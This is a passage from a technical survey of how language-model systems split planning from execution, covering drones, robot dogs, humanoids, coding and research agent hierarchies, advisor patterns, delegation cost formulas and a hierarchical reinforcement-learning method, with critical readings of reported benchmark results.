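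PX4 also requires a signal twice a second as proof that the outside program is still running. If the signal stops, PX4 ends outside control after a timeout and lands, or takes another safety action that the operator has chosen. A language model that needs several seconds per answer can't send this signal itself, so an ordinary program has to send it. With ROS 2, a common messaging system for robots, the signal is separate from the targets, and the drone can hold its position after receiving a target only once. If the language model hangs while the ordinary program keeps running, the drone hovers at its last target and the safety action never starts, so engineers need a separate timeout for the planner.

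### Programs that start before the model has finished writing them

*TypeFly* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2023) connects OpenAI's GPT-4 to a small off-the-shelf drone. The drone sends video to a computer in the same building, where an object detector turns it into a list of object names and positions. GPT-4 receives this list as text, along with the user's request and a description of the drone's skills, which are routines that a program can call by name. A skill can be a single movement, such as turning clockwise, or a combination of several, such as going to a named object.

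The main obstacle was the time GPT-4 took to answer, which Chen and colleagues approximated as

$$\text{latency} = a N_{\text{in}} + b N_{\text{out}} + c$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model reads and writes, and $c$ covers network and queueing delays. In their measurements, GPT-4 took about as long to write one token as to read 2,800 ($b \approx 2{,}800a$), so they gave it long instructions and made its answers as short as possible.

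To do this, they designed a programming language called MiniSpec, in which the name of every skill has at most two letters. The following program looks for an object by turning the drone in a circle:

`8{?iv($1)==True{->True}tc(45)}->False`

The MiniSpec program checks up to eight times whether an object is visible. If it is, the program returns "true". Otherwise, the drone turns 45° clockwise before the next check. If the drone completes a full circle without finding the object, the program returns "false". This routine takes 18 tokens in MiniSpec and 41 in Python.

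The drone also starts moving before the plan is complete. Once GPT-4 has written one executable statement, such as a half turn, the drone carries it out while GPT-4 writes the next. Flying usually takes longer than writing, so the rest of the plan tends to arrive in time. On 11 tasks in an office, the average time from request to first movement was between 1.10 and 1.60 s, whether the plan had 6 tokens or 47. This wait was up to 62% shorter than with Python programs that ran only once they were complete. Using MiniSpec without the early start shortened it by at most 32%.

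The drawback is that nobody can check the whole plan before the drone moves. MiniSpec rules out some mistakes, because programs can call only the listed skills and every loop repeats a fixed number of times. But a program that uses only permitted skills can still fly the drone to the wrong place.

One way GPT-4 stays involved during the flight is by answering "probes", short questions that a program can include, such as whether anything edible is in view. GPT-4 answers each probe in one or two tokens, using the latest list of objects. When Chen and colleagues removed the probe on five tasks that asked for something by description, such as "something yellow and sweet", GPT-4 failed to produce a workable plan for three. It succeeded on a fourth by guessing that the thing for cutting paper would be a pair of scissors.

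The second way is replanning. GPT-4 can end a program with a request for a new plan when the view is likely to change, for instance after a half turn. The software also requests one after a syntax error or a mechanical fault.

Replanning mattered most when the user asked the drone to turn around and go to an apple, with a chair in the way. The drone succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with replanning and in none without it. It completed the other ten tasks in every run. The three failures point to a weakness in how TypeFly divides the work. A household robot's controller can steer around a chair without the planner, but this drone had no such controller. GPT-4 had to plan the detour from the objects' names and their outlines in the image, and it underestimated how far the drone had to move to clear the chair. A better language model might judge the distance correctly, but it wouldn't need to if a controller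 handled obstacle avoidance.

### A buffer between the scene and the flight path

*FSD-VLN* (Zhu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the driving systems AutoMoT and SWIFT, in that its slow model passes down internal features instead of a program. A VLM processes the camera image and written directions, such as "turn left at the grey buildings", and stores the result in a buffer. A smaller network generates the next action from the buffer and the drone's position, heading and previous action. If the VLM has not finished processing the newest image, the smaller network uses what is already in the buffer.

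People can read the actions but not the contents of the buffer. The drone can fly forward 3, 6 or 9 m, turn 30° either way, climb or descend 3 m, or stop.

The VLM comes from GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots. Zhu and colleagues left the VLM unchanged and trained only the parts that produce actions. Because the two halves are separate, a drone could use the slow half of a humanoid's software without retraining it.

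The fast half is fast only in comparison with the VLM. It takes 176 ms to generate an action, and one action can be 9 m of flight. On a real drone, the autopilot's loops would still have to carry it out. All the tests took place in simulated cities, where a flight counted as a success if the drone ended within 20 m of its target:

| System | Success, new surroundings | Within 20 m at any point, new surroundings | Average final distance, new surroundings | Success, familiar surroundings |
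|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD-VLN | 13.6% | 28.4% | 78 m | 26.7% |
| CityNavAgent | 11.7% | 35.2% | 60 m | 13.9% |
| OpenFly | 5.1% | 27.3% | 198 m | 18.5% |

Zhu and colleagues' claim that FSD-VLN doubled earlier success rates in new surroundings holds for OpenFly but not for CityNavAgent. CityNavAgent's success rate was within two percentage points of FSD-VLN's, and it ended nearer the target on average. FSD-VLN also seems to have trouble stopping. It came within 20 m of the target in 28.4% of flights but ended that close in fewer than half of those.

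The speed advantage also depends on which steps are timed. OpenFly takes 402 ms to generate an action, more than twice as long as FSD-VLN. When data preparation is included, OpenFly takes 576 ms and FSD-VLN takes 387 ms, about one third less. The two systems also differ in their models and training, so the comparison can't show how much of either improvement comes from the split.

A further test varied how many actions the small network generated at a time. The drone succeeded on 31 of 154 flights (20.1%) with one action, 26 (16.9%) with two and 24 (15.6%) with four. The drop is small, but it is consistent with outdated images making the actions less reliable. Four forward actions can move the drone 36 m, and by then the image used to generate them shows a different part of the street.

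### Four loops on a robot dog

TypeFly's drone handles one request at a time. A robot at home may be looking for a ball when someone asks it a question or steps in front of it. Chen, Schott and Zhong (2026), in *TypeGo*, present software that manages several such activities at once on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Four loops run side by side:

| Loop | Job | Update rate |
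|---|---|---|
| S3, scheduler | Starts, pauses and stops tasks | 0.5 Hz |
| S2, task decomposer | Splits a task into subgoals, each with a test for success | 0.5 Hz |
| S1, action planner | Chooses the next few skills and runs them | Whenever a step leaves its queue |
| S0, reflexes | Reacts to hazards with fixed code | 100 Hz |

Suppose the user asks the dog to find an apple, report back, and photograph any ball it sees on the way. S2 turns this into two subgoals and one standing rule about balls. The first subgoal ends when the dog has found the apple or has nowhere left to look. S1 queues up to three steps. While the dog is standing up, the queue already holds a search for the apple and a conditional step to approach the apple if it is visible and move on otherwise. Each time a step leaves the queue, S1 uses its language model to generate another. The model does most of its computing while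 the dog is moving, and because the queue is short, few steps are based on old information.

A user writes a reflex as a rule in plain English, such as one telling the dog to step back when anything comes within 0.2 m. A language model translates the rule into Python code beforehand, and S0 then checks the condition 100 times a second without using a language model. People who don't program can add fast reactions this way, but because a reflex can interrupt any task, a mistranslated rule would have the highest priority in the system. The trials triggered only one reflex, for avoiding obstacles, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

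TypeGo borrows its method of sharing the robot's body between tasks from computer operating systems. Each skill has a type that specifies whether it needs the movement system, the sound system or neither. Only one task at a time can hold the movement system, but several can take turns with the sound system. A task keeps the movement system between steps, so another task can't move the robot dog just before the first takes a photograph. Most skills must stop within a known time when they receive a signal, and they report success, failure or interruption. A few, such as standing up, always run to the end.

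Whether an interrupted task resumes depends on what interrupted it. A new instruction from the user replaces the old task permanently, unless the user asks the dog to resume it. When S3 starts a task on its own, such as playing with someone who walks by, the old task resumes afterwards. Chen and colleagues point out that a numerical priority would determine which task runs but not whether the other one resumes.

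They compared TypeGo with two simpler planners that had the same skills. The step-by-step planner, based on a method called ReAct, asks a language model for one skill, waits for the dog to finish it and then asks for the next. The one-shot planner writes a complete plan at the start and never revises it. All three used GPT-5.4, except that TypeGo chose its first action with a faster model. Each planner attempted five tasks ten times:

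| | TypeGo | Step by step | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | 0.87 s | 1.46 s | 3.27 s |
| Average wait between skills | 0.62 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Total time, relative to TypeGo | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Tokens, relative to TypeGo | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Successes, turn to face a person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Successes, series of movements | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Successes, blocked path | 8 | 7 | 0 |
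| Successes, chair in the hallway | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Successes, search for a ball | 10 | 9 | 10 |

On the blocked path, the dog could not reach the hallway, and a trial counted as a success if the dog reported this. The one-shot planner received no reports from its skills, so it stalled indefinitely in all ten trials.

When the user asked for a photograph of a chair in the hallway, the one-shot planner did best. It followed its initial plan, which began with going to the hallway. The other two planners kept replanning and were diverted by chairs already in view. TypeGo has a layer for keeping track of the larger goal, but it did no better here than the step-by-step planner, which lacks one. Chen and colleagues consider the division of work between S1 and S2 unfinished.

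Over all five tasks, TypeGo succeeded in 44 of 50 trials, the step-by-step planner in 42 and the one-shot planner in 39. The extra layers made the dog faster than it was with the step-by-step planner, but hardly more successful. They also used about three times as many tokens as the step-by-step planner and 20 times as many as the one-shot planner. TypeGo's time to first action overstates its advantage, because its fast model picks a movement before the other layers have a plan, and the movement fits the eventual plan in only about 60% of cases. In the rest, the movement mainly shows the user that the dog has received the request.

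TypeGo's most distinctive ability is taking on a second activity partway through a task, which the simpler planners cannot do. When the user told the dog to stop, check its left side and then resume, the interruption added 1.42 s to the time the two activities took separately. S1 spent 1.20 s of that refilling its queue. A question that required no movement added 0.15 s, and the obstacle reflex added 0.05 s.

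### Humanoids and the control of the legs

TypeGo can treat walking as a finished skill because the robot dog comes with software that controls walking and balance. This is harder with humanoids because lifting an object shifts the robot's balance and taking a step changes what it can reach. Designers have to decide whether to command the arms and legs separately.

*Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder and changes a light bulb, describes Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 as a vision-language-action (VLA) model that joins a vision-language module to a network that generates movements. GR00T sends targets for the arms directly. For the rest of the body, it sends commands for where to go, how high to stand and how to hold the torso, and a separate whole-body controller turns these into leg and waist movements at 50 Hz.

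Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device divides the work similarly on the same type of robot, the Unitree G1. In *CLIFT* (2026), the model sends joint angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a heading to a learned controller, which works out commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. The model generates 1.6 s of movement at a time and replans only when the robot has finished it. By then, the images used to plan the arm movements are at least 1.6 s old. A controller can correct a stumble in that time, but if someone moves a cup the robot is reaching for, the hand will keep moving toward the cup's old position until the model replans.

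The company Figure objects to dividing the body in this way. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* argues that robots with separate controllers for walking and handling objects have to walk, stop, steady themselves, reach and then walk again, and that these handovers are slow and brittle. Helix 02, which Figure presented in January 2026, has three layers that each deal with the whole body:

| Layer | Job | Update rate |
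|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the request, and sends a latent command | Not stated |
| System 1 | Turns camera images, touch and joint readings into a target for every joint | 200 Hz |
| System 0 | Turns joint targets into motor commands, and keeps the balance | 1,000 Hz |

System 0 is a small network with 10 million parameters. Figure trained it in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Helix 02 is still a hierarchy, with a slow planner at the top and a separately trained controller at the bottom, although Figure calls it a single neural system.

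In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human help. When its hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip. This is a good argument for whole-body commands, because a planner that can send only arm positions and a walking direction has no obvious way to command a push with the hip.

The demonstration gives much less information about reliability. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure published no error rates and did not say how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would manage in a kitchen with a different layout. If each action succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could never recover from a mistake, it would complete all 61 actions in 54% of attempts. One complete run could therefore mean that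 the robot is very reliable, that it recovers well, or that Figure filmed several attempts.

### Is the middle layer necessary?

Helix 02 has a learned model between its planner and its balance controller. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask in *HomeBody* whether a stronger planner makes that middle model unnecessary. They connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1 and let it call skills for navigating, picking, placing, opening a drawer, and picking from a drawer. They put no learned VLA between Astra and the skills, and they trained nothing for the test kitchen.

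The robot first explores the room, with Astra choosing the viewpoints. Astra then uses the recorded video, laser scans and positions to build a three-dimensional copy of the kitchen in a simulator. This copy and the stored images let its plans include things that the robot's cameras can't currently see. In one demonstration, a person asks for forgotten medicine that is out of sight. Astra finds the right drawer in the stored images, and the robot opens it, takes out the medicine and hands it over. In the other, the robot collects coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away spoiled cartons of milk and juice.

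HomeBody keeps the work that a VLA would do for any instruction but spreads it over a handful of routines, each for one kind of action. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines itself up with the handle by sight, hooks it with a hand and walks backwards. This routine has its own camera feedback. The routines can also retry a failed movement locally and report the outcome to Astra, which can then change its next decision. The robot still has to balance, which Astra is too slow to do.

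HomeBody therefore suggests that a robot needs both a capable planner and fast control of its body, but doesn't need a general-purpose VLA between them for chores that a few skills can cover. The robot can do only what its skill library allows. It would need new skills to unscrew a bottle cap or push 5 ml out of a syringe, both of which Figure has shown Helix 02 doing. However, HomeBody's operators can see which skill Astra called and on which object, and they can replace Astra with a newer model without retraining the skills.

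Speed is another open issue. The clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer is sped up as much as 14 times. Chen and colleagues note that developers often speed up videos of robots with a large model in the loop because the robots pause so long between actions. HomeBody's two demonstrations took place in one kitchen, so they show that the design can work but not how often it does.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot models, reports a test on the AgiBot X2 humanoid that bears on whether humanoids need a VLA. The best VLA had an average success rate of 78.0%, compared with 64.0% for a modular system without a VLA and 56.7% for the next-best VLA. The modular system beat every VLA but one, so the quality of the particular model matters at least as much as the choice of architecture.

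The same survey describes SENTINEL, a system that maps a spoken or written instruction and the robot's joint readings to low-level movements on a Unitree G1, without intermediate commands. That can work for an instruction about how to move, but it would not be enough to find the medicine, because joint readings contain no information about what is in the kitchen.

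## How do software agents divide planning from execution?

A coding agent's environment usually stays the same while the model computes. For example, the files it is editing don't change, and a web page stays open until the next click. There are exceptions, such as an attacker moving through a network, but most software agents have nothing like a robot's balance to maintain, so they have little need for a fast lower layer. Developers split planning from execution mainly to save money, limit how much each model has to read, and let several models work at once.

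The savings come from price differences between models. Anthropic's models include, from most to least capable, Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* listed launch prices of $2 and $10. Much of an agent's work is opening files, running tests and skimming search results, and a cheaper model may do this well enough. The lower layer is then cheaper than the upper one, and it doesn't matter much whether it is also faster.

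A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers can get worse as the window fills up. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, published in January 2026, gives the example of a customer support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens that have nothing to do with the fault. If a second agent reads the history and reports only the essentials, the first reads just 50 to 100 tokens.

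Software agents can work in parallel more easily than robots can. TypeGo could let only one task at a time move the robot dog, but an orchestrator (a planner that directs other language-model agents) can start ten workers at once, each with its own context window.

### Plan once, then execute

Suppose a developer asks an agent to replace an outdated date library throughout a program. In the simplest pattern, plan-and-execute, a strong model reads the request and a description of the project, then lists the steps: find every file that uses the library, change the calls, run the tests, and fix whatever fails. A cheaper model with access to the files and the command line works through the list. The strong model runs only once unless the developer has it revise the plan when a step fails.

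This pattern uses little of the expensive model's time, and the developer can read the whole plan before any file changes. But like sense-plan-act, it relies on what the planner knew at the start. If half the files use the library through another module that the project description didn't mention, the plan will miss them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argues that a fixed sequence of steps is especially unsuitable for research, where each finding can change what to look up next.

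*Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a post by Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Anthropic's coding agent, describes an experiment in which Lance Martin, who works at Anthropic, had Fable 5 advise Sonnet 5 on a task called Parameter Golf. The pair achieved about 90% of the improvement that Fable 5 made alone, for about 34% of the token cost. But the options Fable initially ranked higher tended to do worse. Most of the benefit came from checkpoints during the task, when Fable steered Sonnet away from small refinements and towards more promising ideas. This is one person's experiment, but it suggests that a planner gives better advice once it has seen some results.

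### An orchestrator with workers

In the orchestrator-worker pattern, the planner stays involved throughout. Anthropic's research system of June 2025 is a well-documented early example. It answers a question in these steps:

1. The orchestrator works out an approach and saves its plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several workers, typically three to five, and sends each a task message.
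3. Each worker searches, judges the results and refines its next query.
4. The workers report their findings to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator combines the findings and either starts more workers or stops.
6. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources.

The task message is the command, and Anthropic found that its wording matters a great deal. At first the orchestrator could send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both looked into the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that each message needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. A better message to the first worker might have been:

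| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find out which carmakers cut production in 2021 because they could not get chips, and by how many vehicles. |
| Output format | A table with carmaker, vehicles lost, date and source, then up to 100 words on any figures that conflict. |
| Tools and sources | Use web search and the document reader. Prefer company filings to news summaries. |
| Limits | Leave out other years and other industries, which other workers are covering. Stop after 15 tool calls. |

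In the last row, the first sentence prevents workers from duplicating each other's work, and the second prevents a worker from searching forever for something that doesn't exist. Early versions of the system had this endless search problem, and they also sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question. To fix this, Anthropic gave the orchestrator rules of thumb: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten workers for complex research.

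Claude Opus 4 directing Sonnet 4 workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator could divide the list among its workers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and almost four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A large part of the 90.2% gain could therefore come from doing more reading, regardless of how the agents divided it. Anthropic itself thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. It did not report how a single agent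 would perform with the same number of tokens.

The evidence on speed is mixed as well. Running workers and their searches in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90%, but only compared with running the same searches one after another. Anthropic advised in January 2026 that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computing, and that their main advantage is thoroughness.

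The 2025 orchestrator also had less control over its workers than most robot planners have over their controllers. It waited for a whole group of workers to finish before doing anything else. It couldn't redirect a worker that had misunderstood its task, and one slow search could hold up the entire system.

By July 2026, Anthropic was recommending the pattern as a way to save money. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Fable 5 directing Sonnet 5 workers achieved 96% of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Claude Fast gives the underlying figures: the team reached 86.8% accuracy at $18.53 per problem, while Fable 5 alone reached 90.8% at $40.56. Neither account gives a score for Sonnet 5 alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much Fable 5's direction adds to accuracy.

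### When delegation costs more

Martin also ran the two models on BrowseComp200, an easier subset of the same test. Here delegation cost 60% more than using Fable 5 alone and did not improve performance. Each problem in the full test took about 31 million tokens of reading, compared with about 0.37 million in the easier subset.

Claude Fast explains the difference by the cost of handing work over. The orchestrator pays to write a task message and the worker pays to read it. The worker then pays to write a report, which the orchestrator pays to read. These costs are roughly the same for a small task as for a large one, but the saving grows with the amount the worker reads. If the message is $b$ tokens long and the report is $r$ tokens long, delegation breaks even when the worker reads

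$$n = \frac{b\,(P_{\text{out}} + W_{\text{in}}) + r\,(W_{\text{out}} + P_{\text{in}})}{P_{\text{in}} - W_{\text{in}}}$$

tokens, where $P$ is the planner's price per token, $W$ is the worker's, and the subscripts stand for reading (in) and writing (out).

Fable 5 cost 10 dollars per million tokens read and 50 per million written, and Sonnet 5 cost 2 and 10 at launch. If Fable hands a reading task to Sonnet in a 2,000-token message and gets back a 2,000-token report, the handover costs 14.4 cents. Every million tokens that Sonnet reads in Fable's place saves 8 dollars, so delegation breaks even at 18,000 tokens. Delegation saves less as strong models get cheaper. With Fable 5.2's lower prices, and Sonnet 5 at the 3 and 15 dollars it has cost since its introductory offer ended, the break-even point rises to about 26,000 tokens.

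By this calculation, the problems in BrowseComp200 were large enough to make delegation worthwhile, but it wasn't. One likely reason is that an orchestrator may delegate work many times on a single problem. Parallel workers may also read the same sources, and Claude Fast suggests reducing this overlap by dividing the work by source instead of by question. A weaker worker may also need more searches to reach the same answer.

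The formula also leaves out caching, which can greatly reduce the cost of input. When an agent sends a model the same opening text again, the model can reuse its saved computations at a much lower price. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, explains that each saved copy belongs to one model. A Sonnet worker therefore can't reuse what Fable has already processed. If a task comes with 100,000 tokens of background, rereading them from the cache with Fable 5.2 costs 2 cents, while reading them for the first time with Sonnet 5 costs 30 cents. Delegating a short task with a lot of shared background can therefore cost more than letting the expensive model do it.

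The orchestrator can also lose its own cache while it waits for a worker to report. By default, the cache lasts five minutes from the start of a request. If the worker takes longer, the orchestrator has to process its whole conversation again at 1.25 times the normal input price.

A developer can also cut costs without a second model by lowering the strong model's effort setting, which controls how long it reasons and checks its work. On CursorBench 3.2, a programming test, Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from cheaper caching, but even at Fable 5's prices the cost would have been about 40% lower. A fair test of delegation should therefore include the strong model working alone at lower effort.

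### A cheap worker with a strong advisor

In the advisor pattern, a cheap worker model runs the whole task and calls a stronger model when it needs help. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy*, from April 2026, presents this as the inverse of having a large model delegate to smaller ones. Escalation is the only contact between the layers, whereas in most hierarchies it is an exception. The advice is also weaker than a command, because the worker does not have to follow it.

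According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation, the worker calls the advisor as it would any other tool, but doesn't write a question. Anthropic's server instead sends the advisor the whole conversation so far, including the original instructions, the worker's tools and their results. The advisor has no tools of its own. It returns a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long, and the worker carries on from there. If the call fails, the worker continues without advice.

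Sending the advisor the whole conversation avoids one of the main problems with an orchestrator, which receives only what the workers put in their reports. The advisor can catch an error message that the worker missed. But the advisor is the most expensive model and has to read everything, so this setup saves money only if the worker doesn't call it too often.

In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing bugs in several programming languages, and cost 11.9% less per task. According to Anthropic, adding the more expensive model lowers the total cost when a good plan reduces the number of tool calls and shortens the conversation.

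The July 2026 figures are for SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming test. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor achieved about 92% of Fable's solo performance at 63% of the cost, and called Fable roughly once per task. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes the same result as within 10% of Fable's score. Sonnet 5 alone passed more than 75% of the 482 tasks, at 75 cents each, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. Fable cannot have passed more than 100%, so Sonnet alone achieved at least three quarters of Fable's score. The advisor therefore accounts for at most 17 of the 92 percentage points, though those probably include many of the harder tasks.

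The worker has to recognise when it needs help, which is difficult for a weaker model. In DualDriveVLA, a separate network made this decision by scoring each finished trajectory. Here the worker decides, guided by its instructions. Anthropic recommends that it call for help early, after looking at a few files but before committing to an approach. On difficult tasks, Anthropic recommends another call after the worker has written its changes and run the tests.

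Anthropic also measured the effect of telling the worker when to consult the advisor. A reminder before the second turn raised the pass rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 7 percentage points. But on tasks where the worker would normally have made its first call at turn seven or later, the same reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, probably because the worker asked before it had gathered enough information for the advisor to help. Stricter instructions, which required a call before the first change to any file, raised Haiku's pass rate on programming tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web-reading test by about 4.

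The pattern is a poor fit for a single question that needs no planning, or for work where every step needs the stronger model. It also helps less as the worker's ability approaches the advisor's. Another drawback is that the developer cannot read the advice from some advisors, including the newest Opus model. These advisors write in ordinary language but return their advice encrypted, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the worker.

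### Training one model to plan and act

The patterns so far use models that weren't trained for their roles in the hierarchy. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to both plan and execute. At every turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch its current subgoal, then the subgoal, then one action. Given the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", it might keep the subgoal of finding a cup for several turns while it searches the room, then switch to cleaning the cup.

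This split is meant to improve learning. It saves no money and does not let the lower layer run faster, because one model writes both the subgoals and the actions. Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. In a long task the reward may come only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which of 30 actions earned it. Subgoals divide the task into segments, so the training method can assess the choice of subgoal separately from the actions taken to reach it.

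To do this, HiPER learns two estimates of future reward. $V^{\text{high}}(s)$ is the reward to expect if the agent chooses a new subgoal in situation $s$, and $V^{\text{low}}(s,o)$ is the reward to expect if it follows subgoal $o$. If the agent starts following a subgoal in situation $s$ and stops $m$ steps later in situation $s'$, the basic measure of whether it was a good choice is

$$\delta^{\text{high}} = R + \gamma^{m}\, V^{\text{high}}(s') - V^{\text{high}}(s)$$

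where $R$ is the reward collected along the way and $\gamma$ is a discount for rewards that come later. The result is positive if the segment left the agent better off than expected. Training assesses each action in a similar way, one step at a time, using $V^{\text{low}}$ within the segment.

The decision to switch depends on the difference between the two estimates:

$$\delta^{\text{switch}} = V^{\text{high}}(s) - V^{\text{low}}(s, o)$$

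Suppose the cup is already clean but the agent is still following the subgoal "clean the cup". If continuing has an expected reward of 0.3 and choosing a new subgoal has an expected reward of 0.8, training makes switching more likely in that situation. The model therefore learns from experience when to replan, instead of following a timer.

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also gave other training methods the same output format of switch, subgoal and action, which helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are reinforcement learning methods that do not treat subgoals separately.

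| Training | Without written subgoals | With written subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

Telling an untrained model to write down subgoals made it worse, possibly because a model this small has trouble following more complicated instructions. After training, writing subgoals helped the model with two of the three older methods. HiPER's updates are a modified form of PPO, so the rise from PPO's 81.3% to HiPER's 95.3% is the best estimate of what separate credit for subgoals adds. HiPER beat GiGPO with subgoals by only 4.2 points, and each method had three training runs, whose results varied by a few points.

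With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 90.8% and 75.2% for GiGPO without subgoals. The advantage was larger when the agent had to find two objects and put both away (95.5% against 79.2%), the kind of task where subgoals should help most. But both models are small by current standards, and neither test resembles weeks of work on a large program.

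### Swapping a language model into each layer

The orchestrator and advisor patterns are both based on the assumption that the strong model is most valuable at planning. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) reports a case where the choice of controller mattered more.

Doppalapudi and colleagues' agent defends a simulated office network against an automated attacker. Every five steps, the planner chooses which part of the network to defend. At every step, the controller chooses whether to place a decoy there, disconnect a computer, or do nothing. They first used small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning for both the planner and the controller, then replaced the planner with a language model, and finally the controller too. They trained new reinforcement learning agents for each size of office network, but did not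 train the language models for the task.

The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose language model. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of steps in which the attacker broke into another computer, and the second is the percentage in which it disrupted its target service.

| Planner | Controller | 15 computers | 100 computers | 1,010 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
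| Llama | Trained | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Llama | Llama | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

Replacing only the planner with Llama improved the defence somewhat on the two larger networks but made it much worse on the smallest. When Llama also controlled the individual actions, the attacker almost never reached its target. This result required a good enough language model. On the largest network, disruption occurred in 14.10% of steps with a much smaller Llama model in both layers, and in 11.60% with a 70-billion-parameter model that another team had specialised for cybersecurity.

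On the largest network, three language models used as planners got the same scores to two decimal places. They may all have chosen to defend the same parts of the network, or the trained controller may have behaved much the same whichever parts they chose. In either case, a better planner could not make up for the controller's shortcomings.

Doppalapudi and colleagues did not test the remaining combination, a trained planner with a language model as controller, so the improvement could have come from the controller alone or from using a language model in both layers. The trained controller had also learned to work with a trained planner, so it may have handled Llama's choices badly. Each result comes from 20 simulated attacks of 100 steps, all with the same random seed.

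The simulation also waits for the defender to choose an action at every step, which a real attacker would not do. The study therefore can't show whether Llama would be fast enough to defend a live network, and slowness is the main reason to keep a large model out of the lower layer. The results are still evidence against giving execution to a weak model merely because the individual actions look simple. The defender had only three kinds of action, and choosing well among them accounted for most of the difference in performance.

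### One agent or a hierarchy?

In January 2026, Anthropic advised starting with a single agent. It had seen teams spend months building elaborate hierarchies, only to find that better instructions for one agent worked just as well. In its tests, several agents typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task. Each additional agent also adds instructions to maintain and another place where something can go wrong.

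Giving agents fixed roles often causes trouble because each handover loses information. A team might have one agent plan a feature, another write the code, a third write the tests and a fourth review the result. The agent that wrote the code may have handled an empty date in an unusual way because of something it read in an old file. The testing agent, which never saw that file, may report the behaviour as a bug. Anthropic found that some of these systems used more tokens on coordination than on the work. It recommends dividing work by the information each part needs, so the same agent would usually write a feature and its tests.

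Specialised workers can still help when one agent has too many tools. Anthropic describes a system with more than 40 tools for customer records, marketing software and messaging, where a single agent often confused similar operations on different platforms. Giving each platform its own worker solved this, but the orchestrator then had to send every request to the right worker. It is now often simpler to let an agent search for tools and load only those it needs. Anthropic says this can cut token use by up to 85% while improving the choice of tools.

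Single agents have also become better at long tasks. When a conversation gets too long, software can summarise the older parts so the agent can continue, a technique called compaction. Anthropic expects that the point at which a hierarchy becomes worthwhile will keep shifting as models improve. Gat's argument for layered robots was similarly provisional.

A hierarchy makes more sense for very large jobs that divide into independent parts. A BrowseComp problem that takes 31 million tokens of reading would fill the 200,000-token context window of Anthropic's 2025 system 155 times. Several workers can each read a share of this material and report only what matters. If the parts depend on each other, as they often do in programming, the workers need to see each other's results, and much of the advantage disappears.

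Even at that size, Fable 5 alone scored four percentage points higher in the July 2026 comparison than Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 workers, although it cost more than twice as much. In Anthropic's 2025 test, however, the hierarchy had beaten the single agent by a wide margin. The two tests differ, so they don't establish a trend, but the newer result supports using a hierarchy on large jobs more to save money than to get better answers.

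## What should a planner send to a controller?

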